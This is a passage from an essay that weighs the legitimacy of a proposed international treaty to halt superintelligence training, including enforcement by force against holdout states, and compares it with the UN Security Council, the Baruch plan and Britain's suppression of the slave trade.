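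This arrangement shares several faults that Buchanan and Keohane found in the Security Council. The Council does its most important bargaining in secret, no court can review its decisions, and its permanent members face few consequences for misusing the veto. Buchanan and Keohane nevertheless judged the Council legitimate because the world is better off with it than without it. A council of two could make the same defense if it prevented a catastrophe, but it would have to earn acceptance with less history and far fewer members. It would quickly lose that acceptance if inspectors found a secret project in either country.

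The earlier draft was fairer to countries other than the two superpowers. Every member would have had one vote in a conference that elected ten of the executive council's 15 members, and the council would have reported to the conference on every Protective Action. Those rules would have made the enforcers more accountable, but the superpowers would have been less likely to sign. A compromise would be to keep the two-country council for day-to-day decisions and have an independent panel review attacks, with no seat for the attacker, the target or their allies. The panel could also award compensation. The draft's articles on disputes and Protective Actions do not mention compensation.

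Governments that have had little say in AI diplomacy might also want different things from a halt. Chesterman (2025) points out in *Silicon Sovereigns* that many people in developing countries worry more about missing out on AI than about its misuse.

There have been earlier plans to put a dangerous technology under international control and back the rules with force. A book by the historian Waqar Zaidi, one of those Chesterman reviewed, covers such ideas about aviation and atomic energy between 1920 and 1950. Some internationalists wanted a world air force that would bomb aggressors. A modest version survives in Article 45 of the UN Charter, which requires members to keep air force units immediately available for joint enforcement. But in 1947 the Security Council's permanent members could not agree on the size and makeup of the forces, and no country ever assigned units under the plan.

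In 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the UN an international authority over atomic energy, with swift punishment for violators that no country could veto. The United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union, which had none, wanted the Americans to disarm first and refused to give up its veto. MIRI's draft avoids part of this problem because its training limits would bind the United States and China from the start. But both countries could keep using their existing powerful models, while a latecomer could not legally train its own.

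### Consent and imposed risk

One argument for enforcing a halt against states that refuse it starts from the risk to people who never agreed to it. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky argued that customers should usually be free to choose a product that endangers only themselves, and that local law should deal with products that harm bystanders. Superintelligence could kill people on the other side of the planet, so he thought countries should address it through international negotiations and treaties. On this view, a government that builds superintelligence violates other countries' sovereignty at least as seriously as if it had bombed them.

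This is a good reply to the claim that only the holdout's consent matters, but it does not show that the victims may bomb the builder, since Yudkowsky's own argument leads first to negotiation. He also wrote in the essay that lawful force should come from a limited number of licensed sources, so that people can learn the rules and stay safe. Article XII licenses every member, so a country trying to avoid attack would have to satisfy the most nervous of perhaps a hundred governments.

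A principle against imposing catastrophic risks would also apply to the enforcers. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons that could kill huge numbers of people in countries uninvolved in their disputes. More than 70 states have joined a 2017 treaty banning such weapons, and hardly anyone thinks it entitles them to bomb American or Chinese missile silos. Supporters of a halt can answer that nuclear deterrence may prevent wars and that even a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Those are reasons to treat superintelligence as a special case, but they depend on how likely superintelligence is to cause extinction, which a state that refuses to halt will dispute.

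Britain's campaign against the slave trade is a better precedent for forcing a moral rule on unwilling states. In 1817 a British court ruled that the seizure of a French slave ship in peacetime had been illegal, because Britain could not violate other countries' independence even to end slavery. In 1845 Parliament authorized the navy to seize Brazilian slave ships anyway. Five years later British warships entered Brazilian harbors, and within months Brazil passed a law that effectively ended the trade. Few people now regret that Britain used force. But Brazil had promised in an 1826 treaty to stop the trade, and the harm was already visible in the captives aboard the ships. A coalition that bombed a country that had made no such promise would have to justify the attack by a harm that had not yet happened.
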